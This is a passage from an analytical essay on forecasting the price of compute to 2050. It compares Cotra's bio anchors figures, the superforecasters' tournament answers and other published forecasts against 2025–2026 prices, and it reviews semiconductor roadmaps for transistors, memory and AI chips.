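This method can also account for physical limits. Farmer and Lafond describe an analysis of coal power in which fuel makes up about 40% of the total cost, and the cost of fuel has no long-term downward trend. A typical plant turns about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity, so even a remarkable doubling of its efficiency would only halve the fuel needed.

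However, each component needs its own data and its own forecast, and an out-of-date starting cost can make a forecast as inaccurate as a wrong trend can. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their forecasts with about 570 projections from 13 models that climate researchers use. For solar, 85% of the projections were higher than the median of Baumgärtner and Farmer's forecast. After they corrected the starting costs, most of the projections were close to that median.

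### Asking experts

Experts have a poor record of forecasting costs, even though they can know things that trend lines leave out, such as a factory under construction or a design that is about to fail. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past forecasts find many inaccurate and often seriously overconfident, with the true value too often outside the expert's range.

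*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts from various past years for six energy technologies against costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts and others from models based on Moore's and Wright's laws. The models' ranges included the actual costs more often, and their central forecasts were closer. But both methods underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies, probably because policy and market forces had changed the energy sector. For costs in 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, which is worrying given their record.

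Experts can also be too optimistic. For decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the US were too low by about a factor of three, according to Farmer and Lafond.

Asking experts about a technology may work better than asking them to predict its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex each component is and how much customising it needs. Researchers then use data from other technologies to convert those ratings into a likely cost saving per doubling of production. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The method could be useful for new kinds of computing hardware that have no production record, though three technologies is a small test.

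### What the intervals leave out

The random walk sets no lower limit on cost. Extended far enough, it predicts that any improving technology will become almost free, however much energy or material each unit needs. A forecaster has to add any limits separately, including the one-bit minimum for the numbers in a computation. These limits can rule out the cheapest outcomes while leaving the expensive ones as likely as before.

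Changes of technology are harder to allow for. Farmer and Lafond's data include several cases in which a trend broke, so their average errors partly account for this. But the noise in a single technology's record may come entirely from a period when nothing fundamental changed. Ordinary processors, for example, improved quickly in the early 2000s but had almost stopped getting cheaper by the late 2010s. A forecast range based on the earlier period's yearly noise could easily have been too narrow, and it could not have indicated whether GPUs would take over.

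The tests probably also make technology look more predictable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. They chose these using the full record, which forecasters at the time would not have had. Lafond and colleagues also warn of a strong sample bias, because their data come from experience curves that other researchers had already published. The tests also provide little evidence about forecasts to 2050, which is 24 years away. Farmer and Lafond's main results only cover forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Including horizons of up to 73 years didn't change their results much, but only a few of their records were long enough to test the longer forecasts.

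Forecasters of compute also choose their trend after seeing the data. They decide which chips to include, which precision to use and when the trend begins, and the error formula leaves out the uncertainty these choices add. Researchers derived doubling times of 2.5 and 3.7 years from the same list of GPUs. Over 24 years, the first would make compute about 780 times cheaper, and the second about 90 times.

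## What do the forecasts to 2050 say, and how have they fared?

The central published forecasts imply that a dollar will buy between 6 × 10¹⁹ and 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in 2050, or 60 to 4,000 times the 10¹⁸ FLOP that an owner of H100s gets for a dollar. The forecasters disagree about how quickly compute will get cheaper and about how much a dollar would buy in 2025. There is already enough data to settle the second disagreement, but the answer depends on how one counts the cost.

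### Cotra's forecast and her revision of it

Cotra's 2020 report forecasts that a dollar will buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, that the cost of compute will then halve every 2.5 years, and that FLOP per dollar will not exceed 10²⁴ before 2100. At that rate, compute would become 1,024 times cheaper between 2025 and 2050, and a dollar would buy about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 2050. The ceiling makes almost no difference by then, because FLOP per dollar would not reach it until the late 2070s even if the halving never slowed.

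Cotra worked out her starting point from chip rental prices. In 2020 a V100, the NVIDIA chip that preceded the A100, rented for about $1 an hour. It can do about 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and Cotra assumed a utilisation of one third, so a dollar bought about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Two halvings of the price by 2025 would raise that to 6 × 10¹⁷, which is close to her starting point.

The halving time of 2.5 years is a compromise. Price-performance had doubled every one to two years until the mid-2000s, but only every three to four years from about 2008 to 2018. Cotra thought the slower rate was probably more informative because it was recent and consistent with diminishing returns in chipmaking. But the faster rate had lasted much longer and continued through more than one change of technology, and she didn't want to extrapolate from ten slow years to a period several times as long.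 A technical adviser also told her that the improvement from the V100 to the A100, which was new in 2020, suggested a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years.

Her list of foreseeable improvements partly supports this rate. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, the list amounts to a 144-fold gain over about 20 years, compared with 256-fold at her chosen rate.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, an early critique, found these reasons weak, especially the one about the A100. It expected the price to keep halving every three to four years, or to fall even more slowly as chips approach physical limits, and put the chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic at about 80%. One reader replied that the trend for computing in general may be the wrong one to use, because AI developers care about the price of large training runs, which can fall faster for a while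 as chips become more specialised and work at lower precision.

Cotra called her numbers "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all the estimates in her report, because she had neither read the semiconductor industry's technical forecasts nor interviewed any hardware experts. She thought the forecast was reasonably solid until about 2040 and much less certain after that.

In 2022 she raised the figure for 2025 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, nearly ten times the original, and gave three reasons:

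- The V100 was already on its way out in 2020, and the A100 delivered two to three times as much compute per dollar.
- Large companies get compute two to three times more cheaply than the rent she had used.
- Utilisation had improved from about a third to about a half.

These corrections multiply to a factor of between 6 and 13.5, so they fully account for the change. None of them concerns the speed of future progress. With the same halving time, the revised starting point gives about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per dollar in 2050.

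At the rate of progress Cotra assumed, a tenfold error in the starting point shifts the forecast by about eight years. If nothing else in the model changed, a training run first forecast to become affordable in 2050 would, after the revision, become affordable in about 2042. In the same update, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, though her biggest reason was that she had lowered the bar for what an AI system must do to be transformative.

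### The superforecasters' answers

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on topics related to existential risk. They argued in teams and summarized their reasons in writing. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* converts several of their answers into inputs for Cotra's model.

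The superforecasters predicted the lowest price of a billion FLOP/s on a widely used processor at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Their median answers convert to 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2024 and about 6 × 10¹⁹ in 2050. The price of compute would therefore fall about 80-fold over the 26 years, halving every 4.1 years on average.

Hadshar also used the superforecasters' 5th and 95th percentiles, which give roughly a 90% range. At the cheap end, a dollar buys 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2024 and the price halves every 2.6 years. At the expensive end, it buys 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the price halves every 7.5 years. By 2050, a dollar buys nearly 400 times as much compute at the cheap end as at the expensive end. Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years falls just outside the cheap end of the range.

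Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the question. The superforecasters had to predict a chip's retail price at release, while Cotra's revised figure assumes the discounts that big companies get. Hadshar thinks this explains most of the fivefold gap in the starting points. The question also excluded improvements specific to machine learning, such as lower precision or keeping data closer to the arithmetic circuits. Cotra included these, which shortens her halving time over the next decade or so.

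Longer-term forecasts differ mostly over new kinds of hardware. Cotra expected a technology such as optical computing, which calculates with light, to raise FLOP per dollar well beyond what silicon can reach. The superforecasters discussed the same technologies, including quantum computing and three-dimensional circuits, but gave them less weight. The teams that expected cheaper compute also thought the pandemic had temporarily raised costs, and that progress might return to the older trend of a tenfold gain every four or eight years.

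On the other side, teams pointed to the slowdown since 2010, physical limits, and the chance of a war over Taiwan. Some worried about the supply of rare materials. One team argued that chip speeds might stop rising while designers improve memory. FLOP per dollar would then stay flat even though each dollar bought more useful computing. Anyone who used an accurate forecast of FLOP per dollar to predict AI could therefore still be misled.

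The quality of the answers is a bigger problem than any of these arguments. One team reported that five of its eight members had used faulty data. Many had taken their starting prices from an outdated Wikipedia article, so they predicted future prices that were worse than those already available. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the relevant questions, so mistakes like this could easily move the median. A superforecaster's record is evidence of good judgement, but that doesn't help much when the forecast starts from the wrong current prices.

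### What the tournament's inputs do to Cotra's model

Cotra's original model gives about a 46% chance that enough compute to train transformative AI will be affordable by 2050. When Hadshar replaced Cotra's inputs with the superforecasters' medians, the chance fell to about 20%.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% |
| Superforecasters, most optimistic | 6% | 32% | 71% |
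| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% |
| Superforecasters, most pessimistic | 1% | 7% | 31% |

Spending is the most important reason for the fall, and price is second. The superforecasters' medians imply that the largest training run will cost about $300 million in 2050, whereas Cotra expected a developer to be willing to spend about $100 billion by 2040. Cotra's figure is more than 300 times larger, even though it is for ten years earlier. The forecasts of FLOP per dollar in 2050, 4 × 10²⁰ and 6 × 10¹⁹, differ only about sevenfold.

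The third input, algorithmic progress, works in the opposite direction. The superforecasters expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a fixed task every 1.6 years, compared with 2 to 3.5 years in Cotra's report. But their question was about a narrow image-recognition test, where progress is probably easier than on AI in general. When Hadshar slowed the superforecasters' rate to allow for this, the results barely changed.

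These large differences in the inputs only cut the probability from 46% to 20% because Cotra was extremely unsure how much compute transformative AI requires. Her distribution gives real weight to everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP, so a tenfold change in the compute developers can afford covers only a small part of that range. Someone who thinks the requirement is near the bottom of the range can accept the superforecasters' prices and still expect transformative AI soon.

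The superforecasters' own forecast was much lower than the 20%. At the end of the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, though they had to judge this by whether the world economy grew more than 15% in a year. Cotra's model gives about 35% by that date with their inputs, so their doubts about her model went well beyond its prices.

The model also uses a single number for the halving time, as the critic of Cotra's report objected. Her final distribution therefore leaves out the uncertainty about prices, which is substantial by 2050. Including it would make both early and very late dates more likely.

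### Two forecasts by computer specialists

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directs AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an OpenAI engineer with a doctorate in semiconductor physics, argue that AI able to do most human work cheaply is very unlikely by 2043. As one step in that argument, they expect FLOP/s per dollar to improve between 10-fold and 100-fold over about fifteen years. The current rate, at which the price of compute halves every 2.9 years, would give about 38-fold. Despite their skepticism about AI by 2043, their price forecast is much closer to Cotra's than to the superforecasters'.

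They start from the step between the A100 and the H100, which made NVIDIA's complete servers about twice as cost-effective. Five such steps, one every three years, would improve price-performance about 40-fold. Chip speed rose about 3.2-fold in that step. They attribute this to gains of 50% from packing transistors more densely, 40% from running them faster, and 50% from getting more operations out of each transistor per clock cycle. They expect the first two gains to shrink and see the most room for improvement in the third. They also quote executives at NVIDIA, AMD and ASML saying that Moore's law is slowing, though they admit to mild cherry-picking.

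Part of their evidence for a slowdown, a comparison of NVIDIA's servers, is weaker than it looks. It shows price-performance rising 4.1-fold from the V100 to the A100 but only 2.1-fold from the A100 to the H100. However, the speeds they give for the two newer servers match NVIDIA's figures with sparsity, a feature the V100 lacks. Without sparsity, the first increase is also about twofold, and the slowdown in price-performance disappears.

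In *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, Bell and Gray (1997) thought it "safe" to predict that computers in 2047 would be at least 100,000 times more powerful than in 1997. If computers kept improving by 60% a year, as they were then, they would be 10 billion times more powerful.

The lower figure comes from an industry roadmap, which predicted 450 times as many transistors on a chip by 2010. After that, transistor counts would need to grow by only 16% a year to reach a 100,000-fold increase. Over the fifty years, they would double every three years on average, compared with every year and a half in the faster case.

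Bell and Gray also expected the price of a complete system to fall by only about 20% a year, because packaging and distribution have fixed costs. Bell had some reason to trust this rate. In 1975 he had predicted that a $1 million time-sharing computer would sell for $8,000 in 1997, which is about the same rate, and by his own account he was right. He noted that his hardware forecasts had usually been too cautious and his software forecasts too optimistic.

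So far, progress has been much closer to the safe forecast than to the faster one. The halving times for earlier periods imply that compute became very roughly 5,000 to 20,000 times cheaper between 1997 and 2025, depending on which series is used for the years before 2006. The safe forecast implies a gain of about 4,000-fold by 2025, and the faster one about 500,000-fold. The comparison is loose because the forecasts were for the power of computers, not the cost of an operation.

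### All the forecasts carried forward to 2050

Neither Allyn-Feuer and Sanders nor Bell and Gray give a figure in FLOP per dollar that counts all the costs, so the last three rows of the table need an assumption. Each row applies the forecasters' rate of improvement to a rounded 2023 figure of 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar for the owner of an H100. These rows also extend both forecasts beyond the years they were meant for.

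| Forecast | Starting FLOP per dollar | Halving time (years) | FLOP per dollar in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025 | 2.5 | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Cotra, revised in 2022 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 2.5 | 4 × 10²¹ |
| Cotra's 2020 start with the critic's rate | 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025 | 3–4 | 0.3–1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Superforecasters, median | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | 4.1 | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Superforecasters, cheap end | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ in 2024 | 2.6 | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
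| Superforecasters, expensive end | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | 7.5 | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, current rate | 10¹⁸ in 2023 | 2.9 | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| Bell and Gray, safe rate after 2010 | 10¹⁸ in 2023 | 4.7 | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Bell and Gray, 60% a year | 10¹⁸ in 2023 | 1.5 | 3 × 10²³ |

Apart from the two extremes, the forecasts for 2050 differ by a factor of about 130. Past forecasts of other technologies suggest that errors this far ahead could easily be larger than that, so the spread between forecasts isn't a good guide to how uncertain the price is. Four of the forecasts also relied on much the same history of Moore's law and its slowdown.

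### Grading the forecasts against 2025 and 2026

The most favourable measure counts only the price of the chip. Epoch AI's average for late 2025 is 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. Dividing by 16 gives 8.75 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar at 16 bits, or about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar over five years at 40% utilisation. This may be slightly too high, since a few of the newest chips get their best rating at 4 bits and a lower one at 16.

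Rental prices give far fewer FLOP per dollar. An H100 running at 40% utilisation performs 989.4 trillion × 0.4 × 3,600 operations an hour. At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 an hour, that is 5.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. At the median advertised rate of $3.53, it is 4.0 × 10¹⁷, which is what Cotra predicted in 2020 for 2025.

The two measures differ by a factor of about ten, for two reasons. First, the average chip sold in late 2025 offers 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. Second, renting an H100 for five years at $2.74 an hour costs $120,000, or 4.6 times that price, because rent covers much more than the chip. Newer chips may well be cheaper to rent per operation than H100s, which would make the actual gap smaller.

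The next table grades each forecast by both measures. The last two columns show how quickly the price would now have to halve for the 2050 forecast to come true.

| Forecast | Error by chip price | Error by rent | Halving time now needed, by chip price | Halving time now needed, by rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 14 times too low | 1.3 times too low | 4.0 years | 2.5 years |
| Cotra, revised in 2022 | 1.5 times too low | 7 times too high | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
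| Superforecasters, median | 8 times too low | 1.3 times too high | 7.4 years | 3.5 years |

Judged by the price of buying chips, Cotra's revised forecast was the most accurate and her original was the least. Judged by the price of renting them, her original forecast and the superforecasters' median were both nearly right, and her revision was far too optimistic. Hadshar wrote in 2023 that Cotra's revised figure would "necessarily prove more accurate" than the superforecasters', because the price-performance of the best GPUs was already above the superforecasters' entire 90% range. The revised figure did prove more accurate for purchase prices, but not for the prices at which most people could rent a chip in late 2026.

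It seems fairest to judge each forecast by the measure its author intended. Cotra's original figure was a rent, and as a rent it was very accurate, though partly by luck. It left out the A100, which should have made it too low, but rents then didn't fall as she expected. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the rent of an A100 at about $1 an hour in 2023, and Spheron listed the same chip at $1.48 in 2026. One provider's list price is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that old chips are getting cheaper to rent.

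Cotra's revised figure was the cost to a big company, which lies between the two measures. If the server and network double the cost of the newer chips, as they did for the H100, a large buyer got about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in late 2025. At the 50% utilisation Cotra assumed, the figure would be 3.5 × 10¹⁸, within about 10% of her forecast. Including electricity and buildings would lower it somewhat. This is probably the most relevant comparison for the developers that train the largest models, and her forecast did well on it.

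The superforecasters predicted the retail price of chips, so the same explanation doesn't apply to their error. Their forecast was for the end of 2024, when the average AI chip gave about 3.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar by the same calculation. That is more than four times their median and twice the most optimistic end of their range, only two years after they made the forecast. They were asked about the cheapest widely used processor, which should have given even more FLOP per dollar than the average one. The forecast would look better if they meant 32-bit operations, because GPUs are much slower at 32 bits than at 16, but it's unclear which precision they had in mind.

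Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares rates of change instead of levels. It draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who checked the inputs of Cotra's model and a successor to it against data from 2020 to 2025. Cotra's forecasts were close for the growth of both FLOP per dollar and spending. Her large error was in algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled each year. The superforecasters' halving time of 1.6 years implies a gain of about 54% a year, which was closer than Cotra's forecast but still much too slow. When Crox put the newer numbers into the successor model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

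Errors in the price of compute have therefore mattered less so far than errors in the other inputs, but they could matter more by 2050 because they have longer to accumulate. Going by chip prices, the superforecasters' figure for 2050 would now require progress to slow until the price of compute halves only every 7.4 years, slower than any of the published estimates for GPUs. Going by rents, it requires a halving every 3.5 years, close to the rate Coyle and Hampton found for GPUs after 2015. Cotra's revised forecast looks ordinary by chip prices, but by rents it requires a halving every 1.9 years for 24 years, nearly as fast as the average of 1.7 years for AI chips from 2023 to 2025.

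## How much more computing could better chips deliver by 2050?

Better chips could plausibly raise FLOP per dollar 20- to 70-fold by 2050 if silicon costs no more per unit area than it does now. Cotra's forecast requires roughly a thousandfold gain between 2025 and 2050, so even with a 70-fold gain from better chips, cheaper manufacturing would have to supply a further gain of about 14-fold.

*Transformative AI and Compute* summarises her appendix, which lists where the gains might come from. Better transistors would contribute a factor of 3 over about 20 years, and chips designed for deep learning, the method behind today's large AI models, a factor of 6. Three changes that make chips cheaper rather than faster would contribute a factor of 2 each, and multiplying all five gives 144. The 3 and the 6 are easier to check than the rest because chipmakers publish plans for their transistors and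 specifications for their chips.

### What the next transistors change

A transistor is a switch. The voltage on its gate determines whether current flows through a strip of silicon called the channel. When the channel is very short, current leaks through even when the switch is off, so the gate has to surround more of the channel to keep control.

Until recently, most chips used transistors whose channel is an upright fin with the gate on three sides. A gate-all-around transistor replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet completely. Samsung sold the first such transistors in 2022, in a chip for mining cryptocurrency, and TSMC's 2 nm process uses three sheets per transistor, according to More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack*.

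TSMC plans a second version, called A14, for 2028. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports TSMC's claims that A14 should be 10–15% faster than the 2 nm process at the same power, or use 25–30% less power at the same speed, and fit 23% more logic into the same area. A new process node used to deliver more. imec, a Belgian research institute that develops new processes with the big chipmakers, gives the usual gains in *Scaling CMOS beyond FinFETs* as 15% more speed, 40% less power and half the area. The speed gain is similar, but density used to double and now rises by about a quarter.

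Another change, backside power delivery, moves the power lines to the underside of the chip. At present, power reaches the transistors from the top, through more than ten layers of metal that also carry signals. With backside delivery, the fab thins the wafer and runs thicker, less resistive power lines underneath it, which reduces voltage loss and leaves more room for signal wires. TSMC's A16 process is essentially an improved 2 nm process with this feature added, so the difference between the two roughly shows the feature's benefit, which is 8–10% more speed or 15–20% less power, along with 7–10% more density.

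The largest gain should come from stacking transistors. Logic circuits need two types of transistor, n-type and p-type, which now sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) puts one on top of the other. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* reports that Intel shrank logic circuits by 30–50% in experiments with CFETs, which would raise density by a factor of 1.4 to 2.

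Fabs can make the stack in one sequence of steps, or make its two layers separately, which requires flipping the wafer twice and aligning the layers very precisely. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* predicts that the single sequence will reach production sooner. It also reports that a better way of connecting the lower transistors from the back raised the share of them that worked from 45% to 85%. That is good progress for a laboratory, but a commercial chip such as the H100, which has 80 billion transistors, could tolerate only a minute fraction of the remaining 15% failure rate.

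Silicon eventually becomes a problem because a shorter channel must also be thinner, and charge moves much less easily through silicon thinner than about 10 nm. imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* proposes materials that form layers 0.7 nm thick, in which charge should still move well. Growing these layers directly takes temperatures of around 1,000°C, and growing them elsewhere and transferring them adds steps. Nobody has a good way to add the impurities that make a transistor work, and the best material for n-type transistors isn't the best one for p-type. It would be surprising if all these problems were solved before the 2040s.

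### How much denser chips could get by 2038

The names of process nodes no longer match any physical dimension of the chip. On a "2 nm" chip, the gate pitch, or distance from one gate to the next, is about 48 nm. A better guide to density is the gate pitch multiplied by the height of a standard cell, the small block of circuitry from which designers build a chip. The table uses the dimensions that Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives for each node. "A14" stands for 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nm.

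| Node | Expected | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Density relative to 2 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 (2 nm) | in production | 48 | 132 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 1.5 |
| A7, with CFETs likely | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 |

So density would rise 3.2-fold in about 13 years, doubling every seven or eight years. This is close to Cotra's factor of 3, although her period began in 2020. Nearly all the gain comes from shorter cells, because the gate pitch barely changes.

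Circuit density overstates the gain in computing if the chip can't get rid of its heat. *More Moore* (2020), from the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), a joint forecast by engineers from across the industry, covers six nodes from 2020 to 2034. It projects that the area of a circuit will shrink by 28% per node on average, while the energy needed to switch a transistor will fall by only 11%. Over the five steps between those nodes, a fixed area would hold about 5.2 times as much circuitry, but a fixed amount of energy would power only 1.8 times as many switching operations. The roadmap also projects that clock speeds will fall slightly over the period.

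Density also overstates the gain per dollar if wafers get more expensive. The IRDS aims to keep the increase in wafer cost below 30% per node. If density rises by about 25%, imec's typical step, a 30% increase in wafer cost would cancel the entire saving. According to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*, density has kept growing in the best chips, but density at the best available price stopped growing more than a decade ago.

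### How earlier roadmaps fared

Roadmaps have tended to place the end of ordinary shrinking too early. *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (Merritt, 2017) reported that the IRDS expected gates, wires and cells to stop shrinking together around 2024. By 2020 the IRDS had moved the date to around 2028, and imec now expects the gate pitch to shrink until 2030. But the 2017 forecast was less wrong than these dates suggest, because the gate pitch will shrink by only another 6 nm by then.

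They have also been too optimistic about when later technologies will arrive. In February 2023, imec's *Smaller, better, faster* forecast the 0.2 nm node by 2036. The 2026 roadmap reaches 0.3 nm only by 2038, and at its pace 0.2 nm would follow around 2041, about five years later than the 2023 forecast. The imec roadmap described in 3D InCites' *3D Integration Themes Become a Reality at IEDM 2024* (2025) had CFETs arriving in 2031, but they are now due in 2033. Wccftech's *Sub-1nm Process Node Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* gives even later dates, with A3 (0.3 nm) in 2040.

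Nearer-term plans slip less. TSMC now lists its A16 process for 2027 instead of 2026, though it says the process will be ready on time and customers will start volume production a year later. imec had expected factories to adopt a more precise and very expensive type of lithography machine in 2025 or 2026, but TSMC doesn't plan to use it for any process through 2029 because it keeps finding ways to manage without it.

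### Why memory cells have nearly stopped shrinking

A chip keeps the data it is working on in SRAM, a fast memory that usually stores each bit in six transistors. SemiWiki reports that the SRAM cell has almost stopped shrinking in the most advanced processes. Logic cells have become smaller partly because designers removed fins and wires from them, but an SRAM cell already uses about the smallest transistors the process can make, so designers have little left to remove. The cell also needs closely matched transistors to hold its bit reliably, and small random differences between them matter more as they shrink.

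Gate-all-around transistors may make memory a little denser. TSMC claims that its A14 process makes a typical chip, half of it logic, about 20% denser overall and the logic 23% denser. The memory and analogue circuits in the other half must therefore become roughly 15% denser. CFETs could do much more, and SemiWiki expects them to nearly halve the size of an SRAM cell.

High-bandwidth memory is hard to shrink for a different reason. It is a form of DRAM, which stores each bit as charge in a capacitor. The charge a capacitor holds depends on the area of its plates, so a narrower capacitor has to be taller to hold enough charge to read. The IRDS forecasts that memory makers will start stacking cells in layers once further shrinking is no longer worthwhile, as they already do with the flash memory in phones.

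### What designing chips for deep learning has gained

Much of the gain has come from tensor cores, NVIDIA's name for circuits that multiply grids of numbers. An ordinary GPU core multiplies two numbers and adds a third in each clock cycle. Each of the first tensor cores, from 2017, multiplied two 4 × 4 grids and added a third in one cycle. That took 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 results.

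The circuit also needs less data for each operation. Two 4 × 4 grids contain 32 numbers, and the circuit uses each one four times. In general, multiplying two n × n grids takes n³ multiplications but only 2n² input numbers, so each number is used n times. This is one reason later tensor cores handle larger grids.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs doubled every 1.43 years. Release prices doubled about every five years, so speed per dollar doubled roughly every two years. These figures compare chips at the same precision. "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive, compares 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones, and gives a rate of progress nearly twice as high.

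Lower precision counts as progress only if models can still learn with it. An 8-bit number can take 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16. Training adjusts a model by many small amounts, which round to zero if the numbers are too coarse. The newest 4-bit formats reduce this problem by giving each small block of numbers a shared scaling factor, so that the 16 values cover the range of that block. Chips also keep running totals at higher precision, because rounding errors would otherwise build up. The first tensor cores could already multiply 16-bit numbers and add the results at 32 bits.

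These remedies need circuitry and energy that don't shrink along with the multiplications, so each further cut in precision should bring a smaller gain than the last. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that gains from using fewer bits can continue.

### Moving data less

Faster arithmetic is wasted if data arrive too slowly. The memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's datacentre GPUs, the rate at which they can fetch data from memory, doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At these rates, chips would become about 127 times faster at 16-bit arithmetic in ten years, but only 8 times faster at fetching data. To keep its circuits busy, a chip would then have to use each number it fetches in about 16 times as many operations.

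Better data movement raises a chip's utilisation, not its peak speed. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, AI training uses between 20% and 70% of a chip's peak speed. Raising utilisation from 40% to 70% would deliver 1.75 times as many FLOP per dollar, and even raising it from 40% to 100% would deliver only 2.5 times as many.

One approach is to keep all the data on the chip. Groq, a maker of AI chips, uses SRAM instead of separate memory and moves data at 150 terabytes per second, about 15 times as fast as NVIDIA's B200, according to *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*. But SRAM takes up a lot of silicon, so a large model has to be spread over many chips. This won't improve much soon because SRAM cells have stopped shrinking.

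The alternative is to bring separate chips closer together. TSMC (2026) plans packages for 2028 that hold about ten large processors and 20 stacks of memory, and plans to offer stacking of one A14 chip directly on another in 2029. Larger packages shorten the connections between chips, but each processor still needs the same amount of silicon. The same applies to Intel's goal, reported by I-Connect007, of fitting a trillion transistors in one package by 2030. That would be over 12 times as many as in an H100, but each transistor would not necessarily be cheaper.

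Stacking memory on logic could save money in another way. Since SRAM gains so little from the newest processes, a designer could make it on an older, cheaper process and bond it to logic made on the newest. The main obstacle is heat, because a stacked chip produces more of it in the same area and the lower layers are harder to cool.

### A model of when GPUs reach their limit

In 2022, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu estimated when shrinking transistors will stop making GPUs faster. Their model, in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Two features explain 95% of the variation in their 32-bit speed:

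**log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(number of cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size in nm)**

Doubling the number of cores in a GPU makes it about 89% faster if the process size stays the same, while halving the process size with the same number of cores makes it about 32% faster.

The model extends both trends until they reach a limit. The process size stops falling between about 0.7 nm, close to the width of a silicon atom, and 3 nm. Designers can still add cores after that by using fewer transistors for each, until a core has too few to work well. The smallest cores in the data have 600,000 transistors, while those in GPUs used for AI have at least about 2.4 million. In the median simulation, the process size reaches its limit in 2030 and the number of cores in 2033. Speed then levels off between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

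By this measure, an H100 is already at 6.7 × 10¹³, so the limit is only 1.5 to 15 times higher. But the model leaves out stacking and tensor cores, with which the H100 reaches almost 10¹⁵ at 16 bits. It also treats the name of a process node as a physical size. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu defend this by showing that the names and the smallest real dimensions had shrunk together. On imec's roadmap, however, the "0.7 nm" node still has gates 42 nm apart, and two more nodes follow it by 2038. The model is therefore better evidence that the old way of making GPUs faster is running out than it is evidence of when AI chips will stop improving.

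Their conversion to prices also seems to contain a mistake. They say the limit corresponds to 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar if the hardware lasts three years, but that is the total number of operations such a GPU could perform in three years, before dividing by its price. For a GPU priced at $10,000, the range would be 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar.

### How much of the gain had chips used up by 2026?

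The A100 is a sensible starting point because it was new when Cotra made her list in 2020. In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' breakdown of the H100's higher speed, density rose by 50%, which uses up a factor of 1.5 out of Cotra's 3. Including the 40% gain in clock speed raises that to 2.1.

The Blackwell chips that followed add less to this, because NVIDIA makes them on a refined version of the H100's process and most of their extra speed comes from joining two large pieces of silicon.

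Both the 50% gain in operations per transistor and the gains from lower precision count toward the factor of 6. Switching from 16 bits to 8 doubles the speed, which brings the total gain to a factor of 3. Switching to 4 bits doubles it again, reaching the full factor of 6.

| Source of gain | Cotra's factor | Used by 2026 | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better transistors | 3 | 1.5–2.1 | 1.4–2 |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 | 3 (8 bits) to 6 (4 bits) | 1–2 |
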